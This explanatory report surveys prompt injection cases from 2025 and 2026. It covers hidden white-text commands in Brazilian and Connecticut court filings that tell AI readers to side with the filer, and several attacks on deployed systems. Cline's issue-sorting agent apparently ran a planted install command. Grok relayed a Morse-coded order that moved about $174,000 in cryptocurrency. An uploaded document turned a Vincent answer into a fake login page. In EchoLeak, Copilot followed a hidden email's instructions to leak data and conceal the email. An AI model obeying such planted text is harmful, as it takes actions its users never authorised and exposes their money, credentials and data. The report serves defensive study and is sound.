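The Supreme Court's first case came in September. Macia (2026), in *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado*, reports that two justices, Cristiano Zanin and Alexandre de Moraes, voted to fine a lawyer who had admitted using prompt injection and said he did it out of "anguish". Zanin denied using AI to write his votes. If so, the text had no AI to influence in his office, and the vote to fine was based only on the attempt, as in Parauapebas. On 1 October, Maia (2026), in *Moraes multa advogado do 8 de janeiro por uso de prompt injection*, reported that Moraes had fined a lawyer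 R$5,000. The lawyer was defending someone accused over the attacks on government buildings of 8 January 2023.

At least part of the increase in cases after the Parauapebas ruling came from courts and opposing lawyers starting to look for hidden text. The São Paulo petition, for example, dates from 2025, but the court found its hidden text only in May 2026. Some lawyers may also have copied the idea from the news.

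### Forty confirmed cases in almost six million filings

The largest search took place at the Superior Tribunal de Justiça (STJ), Brazil's highest court for most non-constitutional questions. On 20 May its president, Herman Benjamin, ordered police and administrative inquiries after the court's technicians found petitions with hidden commands. GZH's *STJ abre investigação sobre manipulação de inteligência artificial em processos* (2026) reports that a group of lawyers from Brasília had reported 11 suspect criminal cases from three states and the Federal District.

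Benjamin said that the STJ's AI tool, STJ Logos, already had "specific commands" that stopped such tricks. Correio Braziliense's *STJ abre investigação sobre fraude para manipular IA da corte* (2026) reports the court's statement that the tool's security layers had neutralised the attempts. As with Galileu, the claim comes from the system's operator. If the "commands" are written instructions to the model, they would help but couldn't guarantee protection.

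The Superior Court of Justice (STJ) later scanned almost six million filings. Veja's *STJ encontra comandos ocultos em pelo menos 40 peças processuais* reports that the software flagged 116 and that people had so far confirmed hidden commands in 40. The confirmed cases amount to about 7 per million filings, which is close to the rate of 8 per million pages on the public web and roughly a hundredth of the rate for instructions in résumés.

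The low rate is surprising, since lawyers have as much to gain as job applicants. One likely reason is that a lawyer signs each filing, the court keeps it, and an opponent has a strong motive to inspect it. A lawyer caught using white text can also lose the right to practise, a heavier penalty than an applicant's loss of one job. The total may also include documents written by judges, prosecutors and court staff, which would lower the rate. The court hasn't said how the software searched or how much it missed, so 40 is best treated as a minimum.

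Benjamin's successor, Luis Felipe Salomão, said that all the systems in daily use have barriers against this kind of fraud. He added that Brazil has 18,000 judges in 5,000 judicial districts, which makes it hard to know what each one is using.

### New guidance for courts

At least one Brazilian court had already prepared for prompt injection. In 2025 the state court in Rondônia issued a technical note that, according to Sagin's summary, called for detailed logs, security tests before a system goes into use, human review and expert examination of suspicious files.

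A technical note from the National Council of Justice, CNJ (2026), supports a security programme called Proseg-IA and states that the risk is no longer merely hypothetical. It covers much more than white text, listing attachments, comments and metadata among the places where an instruction could be hidden. A note from Minas Gerais, CIJMG (2026), distinguishes hidden commands, which it treats as deliberate fraud, from the better-known problem of lawyers citing cases that a chatbot made up, which it treats as negligence. TJAC's *Adesão à Nota Técnica CIJMG Nº 19/2026* (2026) records that the state court in Acre adopted that note in July 2026, along with a federal court's security protocol.

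These documents mostly concern what lawyers must not do and how courts should protect themselves, but *Prompt Injection em Petições e o Paradoxo da Integridade Processual* treats a court's failure to detect hidden text as a possible breach of the council's rules on AI. That standard would give judges a stronger reason to check, but a small court without a tool like Galileu would find it hard to meet.

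Rondônia's 2025 note recommends converting documents to plain text, a measure that could backfire. The conversion helps human readers because white type turns black, but in trials by Khodayari and colleagues, models followed planted instructions most often in plain text. It also makes hidden text harder to find in old cases. Sagin expects any future audit to find such text easily in Codex, a national database with about 3.6 billion court documents, but Codex stores them as plain text, so an auditor couldn't search for white type and would have to guess the wording.

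## The Connecticut motion of 2026 and its sanction

Less than three months after the Parauapebas ruling, Judge Walter Spader of the Connecticut Superior Court cited it in a case of his own. Matthew Elliott, a plaintiff without a lawyer, had hidden white text in two filings that told any AI system reading it to side with him. On 6 August 2026 Spader took away Elliott's access to electronic filing, although the court doesn't use AI to review filings. Nobody has reported an AI system that obeyed the text.

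Elliott had sued the New York Bariatric Group, a weight-loss surgery practice, in October 2025. His claims included privacy violations and discrimination, according to 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*. He asked for a default, a ruling against a party that has failed to do something the rules require, such as answering the claim. The chief clerk denied the request. In July 2026 he tried again with what he called a "Final and Conclusive Motion for Default".

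This motion had tiny white text under its heading and at its end. Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* (2026) prints the text in full. The hidden text begins with the reasonable statement that a model's output should accurately reflect the filing, followed by the conclusion that the output should therefore agree with the filing. It also includes an instruction to correct the clerk's denial by granting the original request. The copy at the end repeats one passage three times, each time starting mid-sentence, so Elliott seems to have pasted it in without much care. A second filing from the same day has a shortened version.

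On 31 July Spader issued an order to show cause, which requires a party to explain why the court shouldn't penalise it. He warned Elliott about concealed text and set a hearing for 4 August. Elliott knew about the order, because he emailed the defence lawyers about the hearing that afternoon, according to Harris Beach Murtha's *The First Documented Prompt Injection Attack Aimed at a U.S. Court* (2026). He then hid text in three more filings.

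| Docket entry | Filed | What was hidden | Instruction to an AI system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 177 | 24 July | A request to agree with the motion and reverse the clerk's denial | Yes |
| 178 | 24 July | Part of the same request | Yes |
| 180 | After the order | A joking message | No |
| 183 | Morning of the hearing | A greeting, with the hope that nobody can see it | No |
| 184 | Morning of the hearing | A link to a SpongeBob SquarePants clip featuring Nosferatu | No |

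Only the first two filings contain payloads. Spader accepted that the later messages weren't attempts to influence a ruling, but they counted heavily against Elliott in the sanction decision.

### What the reports dispute

The correct date for the motion is 24 July, as given in the decision. Gizmodo's *Dude Reportedly Hides Prompt Injections in Legal Filing* and Paganini's *Invisible AI Prompts Trigger Court Sanctions* (2026) both give 26 July.

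Spader wrote only of "tiny-point type", without giving a size. 404 Media gives 3 points, while Mondaq's *The Court Prompt Injection Was The Harmless One*, an article by the law firm Jones Walker, gives 4. Neither explains how it measured the text, and the size could differ from one passage to another. A point is 1/72 of an inch, so the letters were about a millimetre high either way. White letters on a white page are invisible at any size, so making them small mainly shrinks the gap they leave on the page.

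That gap revealed the text. 404 Media and Tom's Hardware's *Plaintiff busted trying to use AI prompt injection to win court case* credit someone working for the court with noticing it. Harris Beach Murtha's account, by Brendan Palfreyman, the attorney who brought the case to public notice, credits the judge, who was working through the docket on paper. It was more likely the judge, though a clerk may have helped. Spader's order says "the Court" identified the text, a phrase American judges normally use for themselves, and a case summary on Mondaq, citing the decision, says he read the motion in a printed copy. All of these accounts agree that a person noticed the odd spacing without help from software.

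This way of finding hidden text works only if the text takes up room on the page. An instruction in the file's metadata would have left no gap, so Spader would have had no reason to look closer. After he pointed the text out, 404 Media's reporters downloaded the filings from the court's website and found the instructions themselves, so the evidence that Elliott planted them doesn't depend on the court's account.

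### Why the attempt was enough

Connecticut's existing rule on AI in court filings requires people to verify what an AI tool produces. *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection* (Berman, 2026) quotes Spader's explanation that the rule addresses unreliable output, whereas Elliott had tampered with the input. Spader wrote that the rule's drafters had hardly imagined such conduct.

In June 2026 the Connecticut Supreme Court had sanctioned a lawyer over an older problem, citations made up by an AI system, in *Tov Realty v. Suarez*. *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* (Bush and Gray, 2026) reports that Spader distinguished the two cases by intent, since the lawyer had been negligent and Elliott had acted deliberately. The court in Minas Gerais made the same distinction between hidden commands and invented cases.

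No specific rule applied, so Spader relied on two older ones. Everyone who files a document in Connecticut certifies that they do so in good faith, and a court has inherent authority to protect its proceedings from abuse.

Spader compared the hidden text to an ex parte communication, in which one side speaks to the judge without the other side's knowledge. Courts forbid this because the other side can't answer an argument it hasn't heard. He also gave the example of a party who has an automated agent secretly contact a juror during a trial.

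The comparison with a private word to the judge isn't perfect. Both sides had access to Elliott's motion, and the defence lawyers could have found the text by selecting it. But they would first have had to suspect that it was there, so it was hardly an open communication. A bigger difficulty is that the comparison doesn't fit a message to the opposing lawyer's software. Spader's broader argument, that a filing depends on the premise that "what the reader sees is what the filer wrote", covers that situation better because it applies to any reader.

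Elliott was also free to address the use of AI in visible text that everyone could answer. Spader treated the decision to hide the instruction as evidence of a malicious purpose.

The instruction did not affect any ruling, because Spader read the motion on paper before denying it. "The wrong lies in the attempt", he wrote, and compared the text to a concealed falsehood, which is improper even if its intended victim never reads it. The judge in Parauapebas had likewise held that the offence is complete once a lawyer files the document. This view makes practical sense, because a hidden instruction that works produces a summary or draft that looks normal, and a court that punished only successful attempts would rarely find one.

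### The other side's software

Spader also considered the effect on readers outside the court. In his order of 31 July, he had already acknowledged that opposing parties and their lawyers may use AI tools, and in the decision he wrote that Elliott's instruction was aimed at "whatever tool any reader might use". He warned lawyers that witness statements, expert reports and documents handed over by an opponent could all carry hidden instructions.

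Lawyers who have written about the case think this is the more realistic danger. Palfreyman says that opposing counsel now routinely run incoming documents through AI. Smith (2026), writing for solicitors in England in *Mitigating The Risks Of Prompt Injection*, also thinks opposing counsel is more likely than the judge to read a document with AI.

Elliott's wording only partly fits this. The defence lawyers' software couldn't have granted a default, so that request makes sense only as a message to the court. The request for agreement could have affected anyone's tool, for example by making it leave the motion's weaknesses out of a summary. A defence lawyer who relied on such a summary might have written a worse reply. The wording of the Parauapebas petition, by contrast, suited the opposing lawyers better than the court.

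Jones Walker considers the Connecticut case less dangerous than the Brazilian one because in Connecticut there was no model to read the instruction. It considers both less dangerous than a demonstration against the legal research platform vLex. The Connecticut court had no model, but the defence lawyers may have had one, and nobody has reported whether they put the motion through it. The evidence so far shows that the text was planted, but not that any deployed system read it before the case became news.

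### The use of the Brazilian ruling

Spader found no decision from Connecticut or elsewhere in the United States that directly addressed hidden instructions. He then turned to the Parauapebas ruling, which he read in a translation made with Google's Gemini. The Brazilian court used an AI system to process the petition and his court didn't, but he considered this difference immaterial because Elliott's text could have reached an AI tool used by any reader.

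Bush and Gray say that he cited the ruling only to illustrate his reasoning, and that the sanction rests on Connecticut law and the court's own authority. The report in the Brazilian press that the ruling influenced an American case is therefore accurate only in a limited sense.

### Filing on paper

Elliott must now file every pleading and exhibit on paper, in person at the clerk's office. Spader imposed no fine and let the lawsuit continue. He called the measure proportionate and the narrowest one that would reliably deal with the conduct.

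American courts usually give people without lawyers some latitude and read their filings generously. Spader wrote that this latitude makes up for a lack of legal training and doesn't extend to misuse of the process. He found it "stunning" that Elliott had gone on hiding messages after learning of the hearing. Techdirt thinks Elliott got off fairly lightly in view of this, and the penalty is milder than the fine in Parauapebas, but the lawyers there had professional duties to the court that Elliott doesn't have. Elliott's burden also grows with the case, since he has to go to the clerk again for every new document.

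Elliott told 404 Media that the sanction was unfair. He also argued that it wouldn't necessarily work, because someone could print text in light grey and the court might later scan the page. This is possible, since character-recognition software might pick up letters too faint for a person to notice. But printing removes white text, hidden links and metadata, so filing on paper would have stopped everything Elliott did.

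Palfreyman, like Bush and Gray, wrongly writes that character recognition reads white text on a white background. Character recognition works from an image of the page, where such letters are the same colour as their surroundings, so it can't detect them. A program that extracts the text stored in an electronic file can.

The order allows Elliott to use generative AI to prepare his filings if he checks its output. Spader welcomed such use. He wrote that someone who can't afford a lawyer can now find the relevant law and put a readable document before a court. He also disclosed that he had used AI in Westlaw, a legal research service, to check his authorities. He objected to secretly steering a tool that someone else relies on.

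According to Bush and Gray, Spader did warn about ordinary use of AI tools, writing that they tend to agree with their users, so a litigant who asks only for support will get it in fluent prose. When the argument then fails in court, the litigant may conclude that the ruling was illegitimate instead of considering that the argument was wrong. He advised people to ask a tool to test their position as readily as to advance it.

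### Elliott's audit

At the hearing, Elliott said he had acted as a "dutiful citizen" auditing the court's AI systems. Some of the orders against him consisted of the single word "DENIED", and he wanted to know whether anyone had reviewed his filings. He said he had meant to put the instructions only in the first motion and had copied part of them into the second by mistake. When Spader asked about the later messages, he said they were a joke.

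He developed the argument in an email to 404 Media, saying the instruction could have had only two outcomes. If the court had no AI review system, nobody would ever discover the text. If it had one, the system would encounter the text, which would confirm that AI had processed the document.

The first half of this was wrong, since the court had no such system and a person found the text anyway. The second half doesn't explain how Elliott would have learned that a system had encountered it. He asked for agreement and a ruling in his favour, not for a sign that would identify an AI reader, and he would normally have seen only the ruling.

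Elliott would have learned nothing from a denial, because a judge could have denied the motion unaided, or an AI system could have read the instruction and ignored it. A grant would have been some evidence that AI was involved, because the clerk had already refused the same request, but Spader might simply have disagreed with the clerk. After a grant, Elliott would also have had to report a ruling in his own favor.

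A harmless telltale phrase, like those that ICML hid for its reviewers, would have been more consistent with an audit, though it would have revealed little about the one-word orders that Elliott complained about, which were too short to contain it. The obvious alternative was to ask the court openly whether it used AI to review filings. Spader stated in his first order on the subject that Connecticut's courts don't, so an open question might well have got the same answer.

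Elliott's worry is reasonable. The losing party cannot tell from a one-word order how carefully anyone read the motion, and some courts do use AI to summarise filings. But his explanation does not fit what he wrote, and it helped establish the case against him. Spader noted in the findings that Elliott admitted placing the instructions intentionally, as part of a plan to audit the court's orders. Without that admission, he might have argued that the text came from a template or was copied by mistake.

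The jokes are harder to explain as part of any audit. Spader wrote in the decision that it "defies logic" to hide jokes in filings about allegations as serious as Elliott's. Elliott later told 404 Media that the jokes were partly meant as reminders that he is a human being going through a difficult and surreal experience.

### One trial with ChatGPT

404 Media uploaded the motion to ChatGPT and asked it to decide the case. ChatGPT ruled against the motion. When the reporters then asked whether the filing contained a prompt injection, ChatGPT answered that it had noticed and ignored the text, and that the text raised a concern about credibility.

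This shows that a current assistant can read the motion without obeying its hidden text, but a single trial is very little evidence of how often that would happen. An instruction that worked nine times out of ten would still fail one time in ten. The test also didn't include a copy of the motion without the hidden text. ChatGPT may have denied the motion because the motion was weak, and the hidden text could still have made the answer somewhat more favourable.

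ChatGPT's statement that it had noticed the text is also weak evidence, because a model's account of how it reached an earlier answer isn't a record of what happened. ChatGPT made the statement only after the reporters had asked about an injection, and the text was still in the conversation, so the model could have found it then.

A better test would put the motion through several assistants many times, with and without the hidden text, and would include a request for a summary, since that is what a busy lawyer is most likely to ask for. Techdirt mentions informal tests by lawyers in which some models pointed out hidden instructions and others didn't. In the Turin trials on scientific papers, ChatGPT usually followed the hidden text, though many of those payloads suited their task better than Elliott's clumsy one did.

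### First in the United States

In 2025, before the case, Scott Schlegel, an appeals court judge in Louisiana, warned that invisible instructions could slant an AI tool's summary of a legal brief or affect how a court sorts its cases. According to Jones Walker, he presented this as a thought exercise and hoped he would be wrong.

Palfreyman calls Elliott's motion the first such attack that an American court has caught, "as far as I can tell". Other lawyers, including Bush and Gray, make similar claims, as does Ifrah Law's *In the Age of AI, Litigators Must Read Between the Lines*. They may not have checked independently, but Spader's search for precedents supports them. The claim is plausible if it refers to the first published American decision to penalise hidden instructions in a court filing. Nobody can know whether the motion was the first attempt, because hidden text in other filings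 may have gone unnoticed. Brazil's Superior Tribunal de Justiça found most of its cases only after it started scanning.

At least one earlier American lawsuit involved prompt injection. In June 2025 OpenEvidence sued Doximity in Massachusetts, alleging that prompt injection had been used to extract trade secrets from its AI system. That dispute is about an attack on a company's product, whereas Elliott's text was in a document before the court.

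No second American case had become widely known by the end of the year. *Hidden AI Prompts Pose New Risks For Courts And Lawyers* (Keckley, 2026), published on 19 November, still opened with the Connecticut case, and Smith's article of 3 December gives only Brazil and Connecticut as court examples. These articles are weak evidence that there were no others, since Smith also leaves out the later cases in Brazil. It is unclear whether Elliott appealed.

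New legislation has so far focused on other problems. California's S.B. 574, signed on 30 September 2026 and in force from January 2027, requires lawyers to verify AI-generated material, personally check every citation and disclose the use of AI in court documents. Medeiros and Ross discuss it alongside Elliott's case in *AI in Litigation*. From their description, the law regulates what lawyers do with AI output but doesn't specifically address text planted for someone else's tool, which is the same gap Spader found in Connecticut's rule. It also places its duties on lawyers and arbitrators, and Elliott was neither.

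Courts may not need a new rule to punish the practice. Bush and Gray point to the federal rule on good faith in filings and to lawyers' duties of candour and fairness. They add that a lawyer who fails to screen incoming documents, or to check an important AI summary, may breach the duty of competence. They advise looking for hidden text with the same comparison that Lin recommends for scientific papers. A person would then review any differences, because scanned and accessible documents often contain an extra text layer for legitimate reasons.

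Spader's remedy would be harder to use at the US Patent and Trademark Office. Bush and Gray note that the office charges extra for applications filed on paper or not in an editable word-processor format, so it can't easily send an offender back to paper. It could instead strike a document or end a proceeding. A court could also later hold the patent unenforceable if someone proved that the applicant had meant to deceive the office and that the deception had affected the outcome. The office's examiners use an AI tool to search for similar inventions. A tool that only compares texts wouldn't follow an instruction to approve an application, so hidden technical terms might affect it more than hidden instructions, as with the keywords in résumés.

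## Deployed systems that carried out planted instructions

Two incidents in 2026 resulted in losses. In February, somebody published an unauthorised version of the coding assistant Cline, probably after text in a GitHub issue hijacked the project's AI agent. In May, a message to Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, led to the transfer of about $174,000 in cryptocurrency. Researchers have also demonstrated serious attacks on two widely used products, the legal assistant Vincent and Microsoft 365 Copilot, but no real-world attacks of either kind are known.

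### An agent that read every issue

Cline is a programming tool that runs as a code editor extension or a command-line program. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers set up an AI agent on GitHub to sort and answer issues. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, started whenever anyone with a GitHub account opened an issue, and could run commands on a temporary machine (Khan, 2026, *Clinejection*).

The maintainers had restricted the agent's permissions. It could read the project's code and write to issues but couldn't change the code, and the only secret it could access directly was the key for using Claude. But the agent's machine shared a cache of reusable files with an automated job that published a test version of Cline every night. That job held publishing credentials that also worked for regular releases. Anyone who controlled the agent could therefore tamper with files that the nightly job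 would later use.

Khan, a security researcher, reported this to Cline on 1 January 2026. He followed up with two emails and a message to the chief executive, and got no substantive reply. He published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes, according to the company's own *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026).

### Which links in the chain are confirmed

Khan had tested the attack only on a copy of the project. In his disclosure, he noted signs that someone else had tampered with Cline's real nightly job. He considered the agent the most obvious way in, but wrote that it was "unclear" whether that person had used it.

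Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, found more evidence in a public archive of GitHub activity, which he searched with the help of an AI tool. On 28 January (UTC), an account whose name imitated GitHub's automation made a copy of the Cline project. Twelve minutes later, the account opened an issue in the real project, with an instruction in the title for the agent to install a package from that copy. About five minutes later, it closed the issue and changed the title to "user error".

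| Link | Date | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider could take over the agent | 21 December to 9 February | Confirmed by the discoverer and the company |
| Someone planted a payload in the real project | 28 January | Recorded in the public archive |
| The agent followed it | 28 January | Inferred; nobody has published a log of the run |
| Someone tampered with the nightly job | 31 January to 3 February | Unusual failures in the job's public records |
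| Someone obtained a publishing credential | Unknown | Confirmed by the company, which doesn't say how |
| Someone published an unauthorised version | 17 February | Confirmed by the company |

So the injection step is an inference, but a strong one. Claude carried out Khan's payload in every test on the copy, though he doesn't say how many he ran, and the payload in the real project closely resembled his. The nightly job began to fail suspiciously three days later, and the unauthorised release used a credential that the job held. The credential could have leaked in some other way, for example from an employee's computer, but no published evidence suggests that it did.

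Rizwan says only that an attacker "could" have followed the whole path. The AI Incident Database, a public register of failures involving AI, lists a report on the case that also calls the cache attack "suspected". But an article on the security blog grith.ai, quoted in LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), states as fact that the agent read the title and executed it.

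Bargury is highly confident that the owner of the account behind the January issue also published the February release, but he has no direct evidence connecting the two, and someone who steals a credential can pass it to someone else. An anonymous person emailed Khan on 10 February, claiming to have working credentials for two of the services Cline publishes through. That person could be the account's owner, the publisher of the release, both or neither.

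Bargury thinks the attacker copied the method from Khan's tests. Khan had run them in a public copy of the project, where anyone could read the issues from 2 January onward, more than five weeks before he published his findings. If the project's maintainers had responded quickly to Khan's first report, they would have fixed the flaw weeks before anyone used it.

### Why the agent was so easy to steer

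The success of every test is surprising, because Opus 4.5 had resisted injections fairly well in Anthropic's browser tests.

One difference is that Cline's software pasted the issue's title straight into the model's instructions, with no label marking it as a stranger's words. The "Summarize with AI" links have the same weakness. Unlike most payloads on web pages, the payload also fit the agent's task, presenting the installation as preparation for sorting the issue and instructing the agent to carry on afterwards.

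The model also had no chance to inspect what it was installing, because the package's script ran as soon as installation began. Even a model that would have refused to steal a password could therefore have started a program that stole one.

### Eight hours with an extra program

Version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program appeared on npm, a public registry of software packages, at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February. The program itself was byte-for-byte identical to the previous version, and the package's only additions were a new version number and a script that also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent. Cline released a clean version about eight hours later and withdrew the altered one.

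The article quoted by LWN reports about 4,000 downloads, but its headline describes them as 4,000 compromised machines. That number is probably too high, because download counts normally include repeat downloads and automated systems. Still, the extra program did reach some real users. Microsoft's threat intelligence team saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day (The Hacker News, 2026).

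Rizwan calls the effect on users low and says that nobody took their data. That seems right, since the script only installed OpenClaw, which is not malware. But OpenClaw can be given full access to a computer, and thousands of copies went to people who hadn't asked for it. This counts as harm on the four-stage scale, though most of the harm was probably to Cline, which had to replace its credentials and audit two months of releases.

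Bargury thinks the attacker was a bug hunter, someone who looks for security flaws in the hope of a reward, because the payload was harmless. A day earlier, the same account had tried a different attack on the software company New Relic in a project set up for such tests, but Cline had not invited them. The release reached real users without their consent, so it was a real attack and not a demonstration, whatever the attacker's motive.

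A less restrained attacker could have done much more damage, because the nightly job also held the credentials for Cline's editor extension. Cline said the extension had 5 million installations, and many editors update extensions automatically. The company replaced those credentials on 9 February, nine days after the first signs of tampering. Its audit found no unauthorised version of the extension from that period.

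### The wrong token

The February release was still avoidable after Khan's disclosure. On 11 February Cline told Khan it had revoked and replaced every publishing credential, but somebody had deleted the wrong npm token, a string that works like a password, and left the exposed one active. Rizwan explains that staff had checked their work on a management page that showed no active tokens but didn't list the exposed one.

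Cline has since stopped using permanent npm tokens. Each new release carries a cryptographic record of the code and the automated job that produced it, which makes a release from anywhere else easier to spot. Jobs that hold publishing credentials no longer use the cache, and staff now test whether an old credential still works. The company also removed the issue-sorting agent and says any replacement will be able to read but not run commands. Rizwan concludes that the old arrangement was "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access", meaning the ability to run commands. Designers following David C's rule to assume that an attacker can use the system's tools directly would have reached the same conclusion before the agent went live.

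### A transfer from Grok's wallet

Bankr lets people manage cryptocurrency by writing to a bot, including in public posts on X. It creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, and one of those accounts belongs to Grok, xAI's chatbot. Anyone on X can write to Grok and get a public reply.

In early May 2026, an X user sent Grok a message in Morse code and asked for a translation. Grok's reply contained the decoded text, an order for Bankr's bot to transfer 3 billion tokens of the cryptocurrency DRB. The bot treated the reply as a command from the wallet's owner and made the transfer. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* gives the tokens' value at the time as about $174,000 and reports that the recipient quickly sold them. Other estimates range from $150,000 to $200,000, as in the OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto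 Wallet* (2026). The OECD page is an AI-generated summary that classes the harm as realised.

The evidence that the systems followed the instruction is better here than for Cline because it doesn't depend on a reconstruction by outsiders. Bankr itself said that a prompt injection had caused Grok to issue the order, and the transfer is recorded on a public ledger.

This attack is harder to classify as direct or indirect. For Grok, the attacker was a user making a reasonable request for a translation, so the injection looks direct. But Bankr's bot was acting for the holder of Grok's account, and the order came, through Grok's reply, from a stranger who had no right to the account's wallet. In that respect the attack was indirect.

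The more serious mistake was probably Bankr's, although its statement focuses on Grok. Bankr treated Grok's posts as payment orders, which is unsafe because Grok repeats strangers' words in public. Bankr had evidently anticipated this risk. The Insider's *Хакер похитил $200 тысяч в криптовалюте, спрятав команду для ИИ-бота Grok*, a Russian news report, says that an earlier version of the bot ignored Grok's replies for this reason, and that the developers had not carried the block over to the latest version.

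Before the transfer, the wallet held a digital membership token that gave it wider rights to move money. The Insider reports that the attacker found the token already there, but AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* says the attacker reportedly sent it. If the attacker did send it, a stranger was able to expand the spending rights of someone else's wallet by sending it a token.

Most of the money apparently came back. CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* quotes Bankr's developer, known as 0xDeployer, who said that 80% had been returned and that the rest would be discussed with the DRB community. By that account, about $35,000 was still missing. Some reports described the retained part as an informal reward for finding the flaw. According to TodayOnChain's summary of the BeInCrypto article, a group called the DRB Task Force disputed Bankr's version and said the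 offer to return funds came only after community members had obtained the attacker's personal details.

The recovery therefore depended on identifying and persuading one person after the event. A limit on transfer size or a second confirmation would have protected the funds beforehand. Bankr has restored the block on Grok's replies and now offers account holders further restrictions, such as a list of approved internet addresses and keys with limited permissions. These restrictions are optional, so they protect a wallet only if its owner turns them on.

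### A false login screen in Vincent

Both incidents began with text that strangers posted publicly. Lawyers, by contrast, have to read documents from people who may want to harm their clients. In December 2025 the security company PromptArmor demonstrated an attack on Vincent, vLex's AI assistant for legal research.

PromptArmor's *Screen takeover attack in vLex (legal AI acquired for $1B)* describes how researchers attacked vLex's assistant, Vincent, with white text hidden at the end of a document. The text was a made-up witness quotation containing code for a web page. When a user uploaded the document and asked Vincent to list the direct quotations in it, Vincent included the made-up one with the real ones. The user's browser then treated the code as part of Vincent's own page and covered the screen with a fake vLex login, which sent any password typed there to the researchers' server.

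Vincent did what its user had asked, and the payload contained no instruction to disobey anyone, so a model trained to ignore instructions in documents could easily have made the same mistake. The main fault was in the software that displayed the answer, which ran the code when it should have shown it as text. Web developers have known how to prevent this for decades, so this part of the attack has a dependable fix, unlike prompt injection in general.

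The researchers also found that an answer could run small programs in the user's browser. Because Vincent stored its chats, these programs could run again each time somebody opened the conversation. The researchers used this to display their own session cookie, which a website uses to recognize a user who has already logged in. Someone who stole that cookie might be able to enter the account without the password. PromptArmor says attackers could then have taken client data without a click from the user, but it describes this only as a possibility.

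An earlier version of PromptArmor's report *CaseBreak* warned of "remote code execution", which might suggest that an attacker could take over vLex's servers. The later version drops "remote" and states that the researchers found no way to run code on the servers or take data from other customers. The attack affected only users who opened an answer based on a malicious document.

vLex made changes in line with PromptArmor's recommendations before publication, though the report doesn't describe them in detail. It names no victim and mentions no real attack. PromptArmor sells monitoring of AI products, so it has an interest in the subject, but vLex's changes suggest that the flaws were genuine.

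PromptArmor also advises firms to stop users from uploading documents from unverified websites, and to restrict who can see collections that contain untrusted files. Restricting access is practical, but blocking those uploads solves only part of the problem, because a law firm can't refuse to read its opponent's evidence, which can include the witness statements and expert reports Spader warned about.

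### An email to Microsoft 365 Copilot

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, didn't require the user to upload or open anything. Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their mailbox, files and chat history, then passing the relevant items to a language model. An outsider with no access to a company's Copilot can therefore get text to the model by emailing an employee.

*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes how researchers at Aim Security showed that a single email could be enough to steal data. When an employee asked Copilot an ordinary work question, Copilot retrieved the researchers' email along with internal documents. Copilot followed the email's instructions and put sensitive information in the address of an image in its answer. The employee's browser automatically tried to load the image, which sent the information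 to the researchers. The email also included an instruction not to mention it, so the employee saw no sign that it was involved.

Three Microsoft safeguards failed: a detector for injected instructions, a filter that removed outside links from answers, and a rule limiting where the browser could load images from. The detector missed the email because it read like a message to an employee rather than to an AI system. The filter didn't recognise every outside link, and the image rule was too permissive.

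Retrieval should also have been an obstacle, as it was for untuned text in the trials by Chang and colleagues. Aim's researchers didn't know how Copilot's search worked, but they got around this by writing one long email with sections on many common office topics. Ravia reports that Copilot retrieved the email for various questions but doesn't give a rate.

The attack was "zero-click" in that the victim didn't have to click a link or open the email. But it worked only if the victim asked Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email, so someone who never used Copilot would have lost nothing. For regular users, almost anything Copilot had fetched for the conversation was at risk, including files and earlier messages.

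Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) dates the complete fix to May and the public announcement to 11 June. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 and Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited the flaw.

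Ravia's team also knew of no affected customers. Microsoft holds the logs, so it is best placed to check, but it also has the most to lose from finding a victim. Its statement is good evidence that the attack was not widely used, but doesn't entirely rule out a single careful attack during the months when the flaw was open, especially since the method was designed to leave the user with nothing to report.

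Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind and describe it as a weapon that caused data theft in a working product. The attack did work on that product, but their own timeline shows no real theft, and the only known attackers were the researchers who reported it. The claim to be first also needs the qualification "zero-click". Willison (2025), in a post also titled *Breaking down 'EchoLeak'*, counts about a dozen earlier products with the same basic weakness, in which an assistant puts private data into a link and the user clicks on it.

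### Three shared conditions

Willison calls the combination behind EchoLeak the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to text written by strangers, and a way to send data out. The two real incidents fit if the definition is widened to include access to money and credentials, and the ability to take actions as well as send data.

| System | Text from outside | Something valuable | Way to act or send data out |
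|---|---|---|---|
| Cline's agent | The title of a public issue | Credentials for publishing software | Commands, and a cache shared with the nightly job |
| Grok and Bankr | A message on X | Grok's cryptocurrency wallet | A public reply that Bankr's bot treated as an order |
| Vincent | An uploaded document | The user's login | A browser that ran code in the answer |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | An email | Mail, files and chats | A browser that loaded an image |

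In each case, the AI system that first read the planted text lacked at least one capability the attack needed, and another component supplied it. Cline's agent had no publishing credentials, Grok couldn't move money, and neither Vincent nor Copilot could send a message to an outsider. A list of that one agent's permissions would therefore have looked fairly reassuring in all four cases. A designer also has to look at everything that later uses the agent's output or the files it can change.

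The conditions also help explain why so many planted instructions have no known victim. A page that demands $5,000 can succeed only if an agent that can pay reads it, and the wallet behind the fake Python library had received no payment of the amount requested. The court tool Galileu read a malicious petition, but staff had to check its work before anyone acted on it. Forcepoint, quoted by Help Net Security, rates a browser assistant that can only summarise as low risk.

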